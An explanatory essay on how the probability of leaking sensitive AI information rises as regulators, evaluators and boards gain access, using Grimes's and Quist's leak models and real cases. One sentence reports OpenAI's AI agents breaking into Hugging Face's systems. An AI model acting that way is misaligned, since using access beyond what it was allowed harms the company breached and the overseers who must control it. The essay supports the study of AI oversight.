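# How leak risk grows with the number of parties cleared for sensitive AI information

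## What is shared, with whom, and what counts as a leak

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep much of what they know secret. Some of this information has commercial value, some would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and some is needed by outsiders to judge whether the systems are safe. Regulators, independent testers and company directors therefore ask for access, and each person who gets it is another through whom the information might leak. The question is how much more likely a leak becomes as that group grows, and how much oversight is worth the extra risk.

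Suppose a company has found a way to train its models with a third of the usual computing power, and 20 of its staff know how the method works. A regulator asks to see it, because cheaper training could bring dangerous models sooner. An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, also asks, because the method might explain some odd test results. The company's board has to approve the next model and wants to know what it is approving. These requests are all reasonable. If the regulator assigns four officials, the evaluator sends three researchers and the board has nine members, the number of people who know the method rises from 20 to 36.

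Each of those 36 people is a recipient, meaning someone authorised to see a given piece of sensitive information. A party is an organisation whose people are recipients, and a board counts as a party here. An overseer is a party that has access in order to check the company, not to help build its product.

### Five kinds of sensitive information

Model weights are the file of numbers that a model learns in training. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of the most capable models take up terabytes. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

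An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to build or run. The training method in the example is one. A well-known older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

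Model details are facts about one model, such as its size or its training data. Outsiders often guess at these. RAND, for example, gives a figure of more than ten terabytes for the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4, but labels it a rumour. The line between a detail and an insight is blurry, because an unusual architecture is a fact about one model that a competitor could also copy.

Safety findings are what a company or its testers have learned about the harm a model could do. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a draft blog post from the AI company Anthropic that described an unreleased model as posing unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Of all sensitive AI information, the public has the strongest claim to safety findings, but releasing one that explains how to get around a safeguard could help people misuse the model.

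Security arrangements protect everything else, and they include who can open the weights file, which machines hold it, and what would set off an alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts detailed security documentation among a company's sensitive assets. An example would be a hired tester's list of weaknesses that the company has yet to fix. Losing that list would do the company little direct harm, but it would make the next theft easier.

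### Who the overseers are and what they need

An evaluator mostly needs to send the model questions in bulk, often with its safeguards removed because refusals would hide what it can do, and sometimes needs to see its internal calculations.

An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence, much of it in documents such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, decision logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. Interviews with staff supply what the documents leave out. Brundage and colleagues also list documentation of training procedures as something an auditor might see, so the request in the example is plausible.

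Regulators may see very little. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report only "critical safety incidents", a term the law ties to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Boards can receive a lot of information without asking for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the public get a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. If the full report describes the training method, everyone who reads it learns the method.

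An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Goyal and colleagues place this arrangement at one end of a range and a large body of outside auditors, with more independence and less access, at the other.

Whether an overseer needs the most sensitive material depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of questions allowed and the computing power available. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, questions and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. For catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive. For detecting lies told by language models, access to a single internal layer brought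 most of the gain. The researchers trained small models for the first two audits, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, none of the three audits required the auditor to know how a company trains its models.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts audit information into structural, procedural, operational and technical types, and rates technical information, which includes weights and logs, as the highest security risk. Auditors need that technical information to answer questions about the model itself, so the conflict between security and access remains.

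### Four kinds of leak

A leak is sensitive information reaching anyone not authorised to have it, whether by intent, carelessness or theft. American officials use the word more narrowly. In the Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information for DoD and Industry*, a course for people with security clearances, a leak is a deliberate disclosure to the media, and "unauthorized disclosure" is the general term. According to the course, an authorised recipient needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, so a cleared colleague or boss with no need to know doesn't qualify. The same standard applies to sensitive AI information. A director who forwards a training method to a company lawyer not authorised to have it has leaked it, even though it never left the company and probably did no harm.

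Spying for a state is the kind of leak with the widest consequences. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was first indicted in March 2024. A state that acquires a secret this way has good reason to keep quiet, so the owner may not learn of the leak for years. The theft also harms the country's position against a rival power, and US law reflects this. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that intent to benefit a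 foreign government or one of its instrumentalities is enough for espionage, while for ordinary theft the thief must know that the owner will suffer and someone else will gain. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count for espionage and 10 for ordinary theft.

Leaks to rivals often involve an employee who changes jobs. The main loser is the former employer, which gives up a lead it paid for. It is much less clear whether society loses too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the effect of spreading general improvements in AI highly contested. These leaks are also hard to prove. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had obtained trade secrets through engineers it hired away. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that in June she found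 xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets. She also held that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Attribution, which means identifying the source of a leak, is difficult when a technique turns up at a competitor, because the competitor's own researchers may have thought of it.

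Disclosure to the press or public makes the information available to everyone at once, including foreign states and rivals. The owner does find out quickly, and the disclosure may also have a benefit, especially when it reveals a safety finding that the company was withholding. It is harder to see a comparable benefit in publishing a training method. The size of the harm can stay unclear for a long time. The US course cites the hundreds of thousands of documents that Chelsea Manning, then an American soldier, gave to the website WikiLeaks, and says that nobody yet knows all the repercussions.

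Accidental exposure is unintentional, so vetting people and threatening them with prison do little to prevent it. Anthropic had two such cases within days of each other in March 2026. In one, close to 3,000 unpublished files, including the draft about the new model, sat in a store that anyone could search. The company blamed human error in configuring its content management system, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes the other, in which a routine update to the coding tool Claude Code included a debugging file that pointed to the tool's full source code. Copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. The harm from an accident depends on who finds the material first and on whether the owner closes the gap before anyone does. Neither case involved an overseer, so a company has some risk of a leak even before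 it shares anything with outsiders.

Some leaks don't fit these categories well. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and they name no rival or newspaper that received the material.

### People, parties and copies

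In the example, the overseers add 16 people and raise the number of parties from one to four. The number of copies they add is unknown.

The number of people matters most for leaks that depend on someone's choice or mistake, such as selling a secret, calling a journalist or talking too freely over dinner. The number of parties matters more for network intrusions, because an intruder in the regulator's network may reach the files of all four officials at once, and whether there are two officials or ten makes little difference. But even the number of parties is misleading when they share a weak point. If the regulator and the evaluator store documents with the same cloud supplier, a breach of the supplier exposes both. A single event that exposes several parties is called a common cause. A shared auditor can also be a weak point, and Brundage and colleagues mention the worry that information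 will spill from one AI company to another when both use the same auditor.

Copies are the hardest to count. If the company emails the method to all 16 new recipients as a document, there will be copies in the sender's outbox, in each inbox, on some laptops and phones, and in the backups of three organisations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar case in an imaginary company with no internal barriers. An employee pastes a training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, a colleague downloads it to her laptop, and afterwards nobody can establish how many copies exist. A list of authorised recipients does not show this risk, because even trustworthy people may have forgotten files on old phones.

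The three numbers can change independently. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, was by three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. That adds three people, and it may add no copies if the documents stay in the building. A company can also limit how much each recipient knows through compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people, or none, hold all of it. The regulator in the example might learn how much computing power the method saves but not how it works, so a leak from the regulator would reveal only the saving.

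### Leak rates and probabilities

A leak rate is the expected number of leaks per year from one person, one organisation or a whole group. A group with a rate of 0.04 would average one leak every 25 years if nothing about it changed. At a rate that low, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is almost the same number, 3.9%. The difference grows as the rate rises, because a careless organisation can average two leaks a year but a probability cannot exceed 100%.

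A cumulative probability is the chance of at least one leak over several years. If the 20 staff in the example have a 4% chance of leaking the method in any one year, their chance of getting through a year without a leak is 96%. Their chance of getting through five years is 0.96^5, or about 81.5%, so the chance of at least one leak in that time is 18.5%. If adding the 16 overseers raises the yearly chance to 7%, the five-year chance rises to 30.4%.

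The difference, about 12 percentage points, is the risk added by all three overseers together. Spread evenly over 16 people, that is roughly three-quarters of a point each. Marginal risk is the increase in total leak probability from adding one more recipient or party. Both yearly figures are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to find. The even spread is also a simplification, since one careless director may add more risk than all four officials.

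The choice of five years matters as much as the choice of 4%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before others find them or something better replaces them. Other techniques stay valuable for years. If the training method will be common knowledge in six months, the staff's chance of leaking it while it still matters is about 2%. If it will hold its value for a decade, the whole decade counts, including the years after the evaluator's contract has ended and the directors have moved to other boards, because people who have understood a method still remember it after their access expires.

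## Calculating leak risk when each person is an independent risk

The simplest way to calculate leak risk is to give every recipient the same chance, p, of leaking the secret in a given year, and to assume that one person's behaviour has no effect on another's. Each person then keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p. Two people both keep it with probability (1 − p)², three with probability (1 − p)³, and n people with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise at least one of them leaks, so the chance of a leak is

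P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person's chance of leaking, p, is one in a thousand and 20 people know the secret, the chance that all 20 keep it is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so the chance of a leak is about 2%.

### Adding time and unequal people

Few secrets have to last exactly a year, so a leak rate is easier to work with than a yearly probability. Suppose one person's leak rate is λ (lambda) per year and the secret has to last t years. Divide that time into m short slices. The person's chance of leaking in any one slice is about λt/m, and the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this number approaches exp(−λt), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λt. For n people with the same rate, multiply n of these together:

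P = 1 − exp(−λnt)

At low rates, λ and p are almost the same number.

The expected number of leaks is λnt, so 20 people holding a secret for ten years run the same risk as 200 people holding it for one. Both cases come to 200 person-years, and at a rate of 0.001 leaks per person per year, each has an 18.1% chance of a leak.

Real recipients differ in how careful and how loyal they are. If each has a separate rate, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the chance that all of them keep the secret is exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × …, and multiplying these terms means adding the rates:

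P = 1 − exp(−t × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

The total leak risk depends only on the sum of the individual leak rates. In the earlier example, 16 officials, researchers and directors might learn the training method. If 15 of them have a rate of 0.0005 and one director, who forwards everything to a personal email account, has a rate of 0.02, the rates add up to 0.0275, for a yearly risk of 2.7%. Leaving out that director cuts the risk to 0.7%, while leaving out the other 15 only cuts it to 2.0%. However, the company seldom knows in advance which of the 16 forwards material to a personal account.

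### Twenty insiders or a thousand

Suppose a company shares a secret with 50 overseers, and everyone has a leak rate of 0.001 a year. If 20 insiders already know the secret, the yearly risk of a leak rises from 2.0% to 6.8%, an increase of 4.8 percentage points. If 1,000 insiders already know it, the risk rises from 63.2% to 65.0%, an increase of 1.8 points.

Overseers add to the total risk only in cases where no insider would have leaked. Fifty overseers at this rate have a 4.9% chance of leaking in a year. With 20 insiders, the chance that none of them leaks is 98.0%, so the overseers add 98.0% of 4.9%, or 4.8 percentage points. With 1,000 insiders, that chance falls to 36.8%, and the overseers add 1.8 points. In general, adding k people to a group of n raises the risk by exp(−λnt) × (1 − exp(−λkt)).

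| Insiders who know | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with 50 overseers | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 4.4 |
| 500 | 39.3% | 42.3% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 95.3% | 0.2 |

When the expected number of leaks is well below one, the risk of at least one leak is nearly equal to it, so doubling the group almost doubles the risk. With a thousand insiders, the expected number is one leak a year, but the risk is only 63% because some years would bring two or three leaks and others none. At three expected leaks a year, the risk is 95%, so adding more people can raise it only slightly.

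The overseers can therefore easily become the main source of risk for a closely held secret. Adding them to the circle of 20 cuts the average wait for the first leak from 50 years to about 14 and raises the five-year risk from 9.5% to 29.5%. In the circle of 1,000, they shorten the average wait of one year by 17 days and raise the five-year risk from 99.3% to 99.5%.

A company that has told 1,000 employees a secret therefore has a weak case for refusing to tell 50 overseers on the grounds that they might leak it. This reasoning assumes that the first leak does all the damage, as when somebody posts the secret online. The overseers add 0.05 expected leaks a year however many people already know the secret, and later leaks can do more damage. If the first leak goes to a rival company that keeps quiet about it, a later leak to a foreign government is a new loss, which the chance of "at least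 one leak" doesn't reflect.

The contrast between the circles also depends on the leak rate. If people leak a hundred times less often, at 0.00001 a year, the 1,000 insiders have only a 1.0% chance of a leak, and the overseers add about 0.05 percentage points to the risk in either circle. So the company needs a rough estimate of the real rate to tell whether the overseers' added risk differs much between the circles.

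### Grimes's estimate from three scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate one. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to know how long a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. The formula is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out by time t, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's yearly chance of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as theft by a hacker. For small groups, φ is almost the same as λn, and the formula becomes the yearly one derived above.

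Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed its mass surveillance of internet users in 2013. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and kept withholding treatment after penicillin was known to cure it. Frederic Whitehurst, of the FBI's crime laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about unsound forensic methods before the scandal became public in 1998.

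Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The NSA secret came out after six years, so tφ is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and the yearly leak rate φ is 0.1155. Dividing that rate among 30,000 people gives each person a yearly chance of leaking, p, of about 4 in a million.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million people per year |
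|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The widely quoted "4 in a million" is the NSA figure alone, which Grimes chose because it was the lowest and so the most favorable to conspiracy theorists. At that rate, a group can keep its chance of exposure under 5% for five years with at most about 2,521 members, for ten years with 1,257, and for a century with 125. (A table in the paper has 2,531 for five years, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives 2,521.) A Moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have reached a 95% chance of exposure in 3.7 years.

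These limits are low because 5% is a strict threshold. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but at a leak rate of 4 in a million per person per year, a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure. A company might well want a 5% threshold for its most valuable secrets, but that is a choice about how much risk to tolerate, not a finding about how people behave.

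### Testing the estimate

Each value of p comes from a single event, which gives very little information about a rate. A group that leaks on average once in 237 years has a 2.5% chance of leaking within the first six, and a group that leaks on average every 1.6 years has the same chance of lasting six years without a leak. Exposure after six years is therefore compatible with group rates more than a hundred times apart. By definition, half of secrets come out before their chance of exposure reaches 50%, so the estimates are not true lower bounds, although Grimes calls them that.

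The headcounts are also doubtful, as Grimes acknowledges. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff. The 6,700 is the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, because Grimes couldn't find historical figures. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the number who knew about the NSA programme may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the estimate of p rises a hundredfold, to about 400 in a million. In the FBI case, Grimes mentions that 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. Counting only them gives a p of 4,400 in a million, or about one person in 230 each year.

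Still, the narrowest count isn't obviously the right one. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, discusses Dentith's earlier objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. Snowden and Buxtun learned of them through their jobs, and Whitehurst had no part in the fraud. Hagen answers that all three worked inside the institutions involved. On this view, the relevant count is the number of people who were in a position to find out, which Hagen calls "hopelessly vague and immeasurable". An AI company has the same problem, because its list of authorised recipients leaves out the systems administrator who can open the folder and the colleague who overhears a meeting.

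Grimes chose all three secrets because they had come out, but this doesn't necessarily make people look leakier than they are. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, studied a similar problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because it collapses on its own. If all cartels face the same yearly risks, the ones that get caught last as long on average as the rest, so their average duration isn't biased. If the risks differ between cartels, the average can be too high or too low. Harrington and Wei found that the bias was modest in practice.

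Their other result is more damaging for Grimes. Even without that bias, you can't separate the chance of discovery from the chance of collapse using only the durations of discovered cartels. Secrets can likewise become worthless before they leak. Suppose that each year a secret has a 2% chance of leaking and a 10% chance of becoming worthless. Secrets that leak will have lasted about eight and a half years on average, because most of those that might have leaked later became worthless first. Inferring the leak rate from that average alone gives nearly 12% a year, about six times the true figure. For AI techniques that stay valuable for only months, the error could be even larger.

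Selection pushes the estimate up, and the inflated headcounts push it down. Grimes thinks the headcounts have the larger effect, and points to small conspiracies such as Watergate that came out quickly. This may be right, but nobody can check it because, as Hagen notes, no one can count the secrets that never came out.

The three secrets were also scandals, and Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all objected to what their institutions were doing. A cheaper way to train a model gives nobody that reason to speak out, but a hidden safety finding might, so the three cases are a better guide to safety findings than to training methods. Training methods do have buyers, though, and there was no obvious market for the FBI's flawed hair analysis. None of the three cases involved a sale, an accident or a spy, but rates of spying have been measured in classified programmes.

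Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, and Hagen shows that this is false even for the cases Grimes uses. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, revealed more. Little came of these disclosures until Snowden produced proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Some of the study's results had also been in medical journals all along.

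Hagen uses these episodes to argue that conspiracies can survive leaks. But they also show that leaks are more common than public exposures, so a rate fitted to exposures underestimates how often people leak. For AI secrets, a leak matters even if it never becomes public, because a competitor who receives a training method can test it directly.

Hagen's objection to the Tuskegee dates is weaker than it first appears. Grimes counts from 1947, when withholding penicillin made the study unethical, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Hagen argues that the secret therefore lasted 40 years, and that this precedent alone refutes the claim that large conspiracies soon fail. Counting from 1932 does lower the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million, which would make it the lowest of the three. But even at Grimes's own rate of 4.09 in a million, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three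 chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so the formula predicts that such a secret will occasionally last that long.

### Groups that shrink or grow

Three days after Grimes's paper appeared, Jonathan Jones posted *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* on the journal's website under the name nmrqip (2016). He pointed out an error in how Grimes handled shrinking groups. To account for conspirators dying, Grimes had put the number still alive into the formula for a group of constant size. In effect, this gave the risk for a group that had always been as small as the number of survivors. In one of the paper's examples, 5,000 people each have a p of 5 in a million and their number halves every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that is out cannot become secret again.

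Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the point that March. The corrected formula adds up the risk at each moment using the size of the group at that moment:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

In the same example, this gives about 20% after 14 years, and the figure keeps rising towards 30%. Grimes also corrected the group size at which the risk passes 5% for a one-off event whose participants gradually die. The original paper gave about 650 people, and the correction gives about 1,328 people within ten years. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first was based on the peak of the faulty curve, whenever it came, and the second has a time limit.

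The figures for groups of constant size, including the 2,521 and the 1,257, didn't change. Robbins and Richard Tol, who joined the discussion under Jones's comment, argued that this left a textbook curve backed by three data points, and Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none.

The corrected formula is useful for overseers because they come and go, but those who leave may still pose a risk. Robbins questions whether even death ends the risk, since people leave papers behind. Suppose an evaluator assigns three new researchers to a company's secret each year, replacing the previous three. Counting only the current three gives 15 person-years over five years and, at a rate of 0.001 leaks per person per year, a 1.5% risk. But former researchers still remember the secret, so by the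 fifth year 15 people know it. Counting everyone who has learned it gives 45 person-years and a 4.4% risk.

Growth in the number of people who know a secret can affect leak risk more than the starting number. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected formula to an imagined cover-up by public health bodies with 52,765 staff, which would take 171 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure. Adding the researchers who would have had to join as the number of papers on the disease grew cut that to 50 weeks.

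The 2021 paper also reveals a fault that the correction left in place. Grimes uses φ, a probability, as if it were a rate. A probability can't exceed 1, so if time is in years the formula never lets a group reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years, however large the group is. That is why several of the 2016 results cluster between 3.15 and 3.7 years. In 2021 Grimes switched to weeks, and the formula gave 45 weeks for a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees to reach 95%. With time in years, it would have given about 3.1 years. The plain version, 1 − exp(−λnt), gives about 43 weeks in either unit. The fault makes little difference for groups of a few thousand or fewer. For example, the plain version gives a five-year limit of 2,508 people instead of 2,521.

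### What a small circle can use

None of this gives an AI company a dependable value for p, but the relationship between risk and group size holds up. Hagen, the harshest of these critics, accepts that a larger group is more prone to exposure if all else is equal. Grimes suggests that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. An AI company would like to keep its most valuable technique within such a group, but adding overseers adds members.

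As long as the risk is small, the company can also work out how much a larger group multiplies it without knowing the leak rate. Suppose again that 50 overseers join a circle of 20 insiders, and that each person has the same independent chance of leaking. The yearly risk rises from 0.008% to 0.029% with Grimes's lowest estimate, from 0.5% to 1.7% with the FBI estimate, and from 2.0% to 6.8% with a rate of 0.001. In each case the risk becomes about 3.5 times as large because the group does. The company still needs the rate to know the risk itself, which could be one in 12,000 or one in 50 before the overseers join.

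## When risk grows faster or slower than the number of people

If everyone leaks independently, adding 50 overseers to 20 insiders makes the risk 3.5 times as large. But people who share a secret also talk to each other about it, sometimes where strangers can hear. Twenty people can form 190 pairs and 70 can form 2,415, so if most leaks came from overheard conversations between colleagues, the risk would become almost 13 times as large.

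Quist (1993), in *Security Classification of Information*, built a model that includes such conversations. Arvin Quist, the classification officer at Oak Ridge K-25, a US nuclear site in Tennessee, wanted to know how long information can usefully stay classified. He thought the number of people who know a secret might be a better guide than its age. Officials could, for example, downgrade Top Secret information once more than about 1,000 people are authorised to know it. The model, in the appendix *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, covers only disclosures that reach an adversary government.

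### Spies and slips

For deliberate disclosure, Quist multiplies the number of people who know the secret by a constant of about 1 in 100,000, so ten people pose ten times the risk of one. He based the constant on the number of cleared Americans publicly known to have passed secrets to foreign governments in recent decades. It has no time period, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly leak rate. Quist leaves out Washington leaks, partly because he suspects that officials may have unofficially approved them. Counting them all as deliberate disclosures would raise the constant to 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 1,000.

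Accidents take more steps. Somebody has to put the secret into a message that was meant to be unclassified, and any reviewer has to miss it. Then a copy has to reach someone unauthorised, and that person has to pass it on. Quist multiplies these together:

risk = people × messages per person × carelessness × review × copies × unauthorised recipient × onward passing

| Factor | Meaning | Quist's rough values |
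|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Chance that a message contains the secret by mistake | 1 in 10,000 when writing to outsiders; 1 in 1,000 when speaking to outsiders or writing to colleagues; 1 in 100 when talking to colleagues |
| Review | Chance that reviewers miss it | 1 with no review; 1 in 100 with one review; 1 in 100,000 with two |
| Copies | Average number of copies of each message | One for a letter; several thousand for a journal article |
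| Unauthorised recipient | Chance that someone unauthorised receives it | 1 when the message goes to an outsider; 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for an internal document; 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 for talk in public places |
| Onward passing | Chance that this person passes it to an adversary government | 1 in 100,000 for a random stranger; about 1 in 100 where an adversary targets the project's staff; up to 1 in 10 for internal documents |

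Suppose that 36 people at an AI company and its overseers know a training method, and each sends colleagues 50 emails a year about the project, with three copies of each email. If 1 in 1,000 of these 1,800 emails contains the method by mistake, about 1.8 emails a year will contain it, in 5.4 copies. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching an unauthorised reader, there will be about 0.05 such readers a year, or one every 19 years. The numbers of emails and copies are invented, and the other figures are Quist's.

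In the broad sense, the leak has already happened at this point. Whether the information reaches a foreign government depends on the onward-passing factor. The yearly chance is about one in two million if the reader is a random member of the public, but it could be one in 185 if an adversary is collecting the project's documents. A single reviewer who catches 99% of mistakes would cut either chance a hundredfold, which is why Quist recommends at least one review for every document that touches on a classified project.

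Quist mentions that internal documents can reach unauthorised people when an organisation later makes them available to auditors or regulators. For example, an AI company could decide not to tell an auditor about a training method, then hand over old project emails in which an engineer describes it.

The risk from all of these routes grows in proportion to headcount, because each message has one author. Quist's numbers are much less reliable than that relationship. He warns that the constants may be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and that their relative sizes may matter more than their values. If the four probabilities in the chain were each ten times too low, the result would be 10,000 times too low. Quist thought there were too many uncertainties for officials to use these equations to decide how long a secret should stay classified.

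His model also stops when the secret reaches the adversary, and leaves out recipients who repeat a leaked secret in their own writing. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz studied this kind of spread in *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy* (2005) to work out when a personal fact stops being private in law. He argues that the number of people who know a fact is not enough to predict how far it will travel. That also depends on who they are, what they gain by repeating it, what customs restrain them, and whether it means anything without other information. A hundred people may keep one fact to themselves while another, known to two people, is bound to get out. American courts haven't agreed on how many people can know a fact before it stops being private. In Georgia a person can tell dozens of people something sensitive without making it public, but under Ohio law telling four co-workers was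 enough to lose protection.

The same differences apply to AI secrets. A stranger who overhears part of a training method may not understand it well enough to repeat it. The news that a new model failed a safety test is easy to repeat, and many people would want to hear it.

### Overheard conversations

Conversations between colleagues are different because each one needs two people who know the secret. Each of N people can talk to N − 1 others, but N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Above about 50 people, ten times the people gives about a hundred times the pairs and the risk from conversations. Quist notes that this is consistent with Benjamin Franklin's saying that three may keep a secret if two of them are dead, since one person makes no pairs.

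Only some pairs meet, so Quist multiplies the number of pairs by an interaction constant to get the number of conversations in insecure places over a year. He suggests finding the constant by surveying a group of about 100 people for a week. He expects people to be more careless in these conversations than anywhere else. They feel safe with a cleared colleague, and when they try to talk around the secret they often reveal it. Nobody can review a conversation beforehand. Quist cites a 1988 newspaper report that Japanese companies put people with tape recorders on commuter trains to pick up careless talk.

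Suppose that 100 people know a secret and each pair talks about the project in public twice a year, making 9,900 conversations. At Quist's carelessness rate of 1 in 100, 99 of them contain a slip. If an uncleared person overhears 1 in 100 of those slips, strangers hear the secret about once a year. If the strangers are random, the expected number of disclosures to an adversary is 0.00001 a year. The expected number from deliberate spying by the same 100 people is 0.001 a year, a hundred times as many, if Quist's spying constant is read as a yearly figure. But if a foreign agent sits in the bar where the staff drink, the expected number from overheard talk is 0.01 a year, ten times the spying figure.

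Conversations are therefore the larger risk only when somebody is listening for them. For an AI company, that could be a rival's engineer who happens to be at the next table, which may not be rare where several AI companies have offices close together.

The square law can't hold indefinitely as a project grows. In a project of 10,000 people, most staff never meet most of the others, and Quist supposes that one person deals with a few hundred colleagues at most. If everyone talks to 100 colleagues, the number of pairs is 50 times the number of people, so risk is again proportional to headcount, though the risk per person is much higher than in a small group.

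Quist suggests two ways to allow for this. One is to cap the number of people in the formula at 100, but then a project of 10,000 has no more conversations than a project of 100, which can't be right. The other is to use an "effective" number of people, so that 1,000 staff might count as 300 or fewer. Three hundred people make 44,850 pairs, about nine times as many as 100 people make, so the number of pairs grows almost in proportion to the number of staff.

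Quist also worked out what happens when 1,000 people who know a secret work in isolated groups:

| Number of groups | People per group | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 49,500 |
| 100 | 10 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Ten separate groups of 100 people contain 49,500 pairs in total (4,950 each), about a tenth as many as one undivided group of 1,000. Everyone still knows the secret, so dividing people up reduces only the opportunities for careless talk. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, divided its workers for a different reason, which was to have each know as little as possible in case one was a spy. The reduction in careless talk is also smaller in practice, because a group of 1,000 has usually split into smaller circles already.

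Four years earlier, J. Michael Steele, a statistician then at Princeton, had published a square law in *Models for Managing Secrets* (1989). The paper uses elementary probability models to study how long a secret can last, and in one of them the likelihood of disclosure rises as the square of the number of people who know. Its keywords include "clique communication model". A clique is a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else, so it has N(N−1)/2 links, the same as Quist's number of pairs. Under a square law, doubling the number of people who know cuts the average time to the first leak to about a quarter. The two models agree because they count the same links, so their agreement is not evidence that real leaks follow a square law.

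Steele also compared ways of making secrets last longer, and spreading disinformation looked promising in one of the models. A company could circulate false training recipes alongside the real one, but this would be a poor way to treat a regulator, who needs to know which is real.

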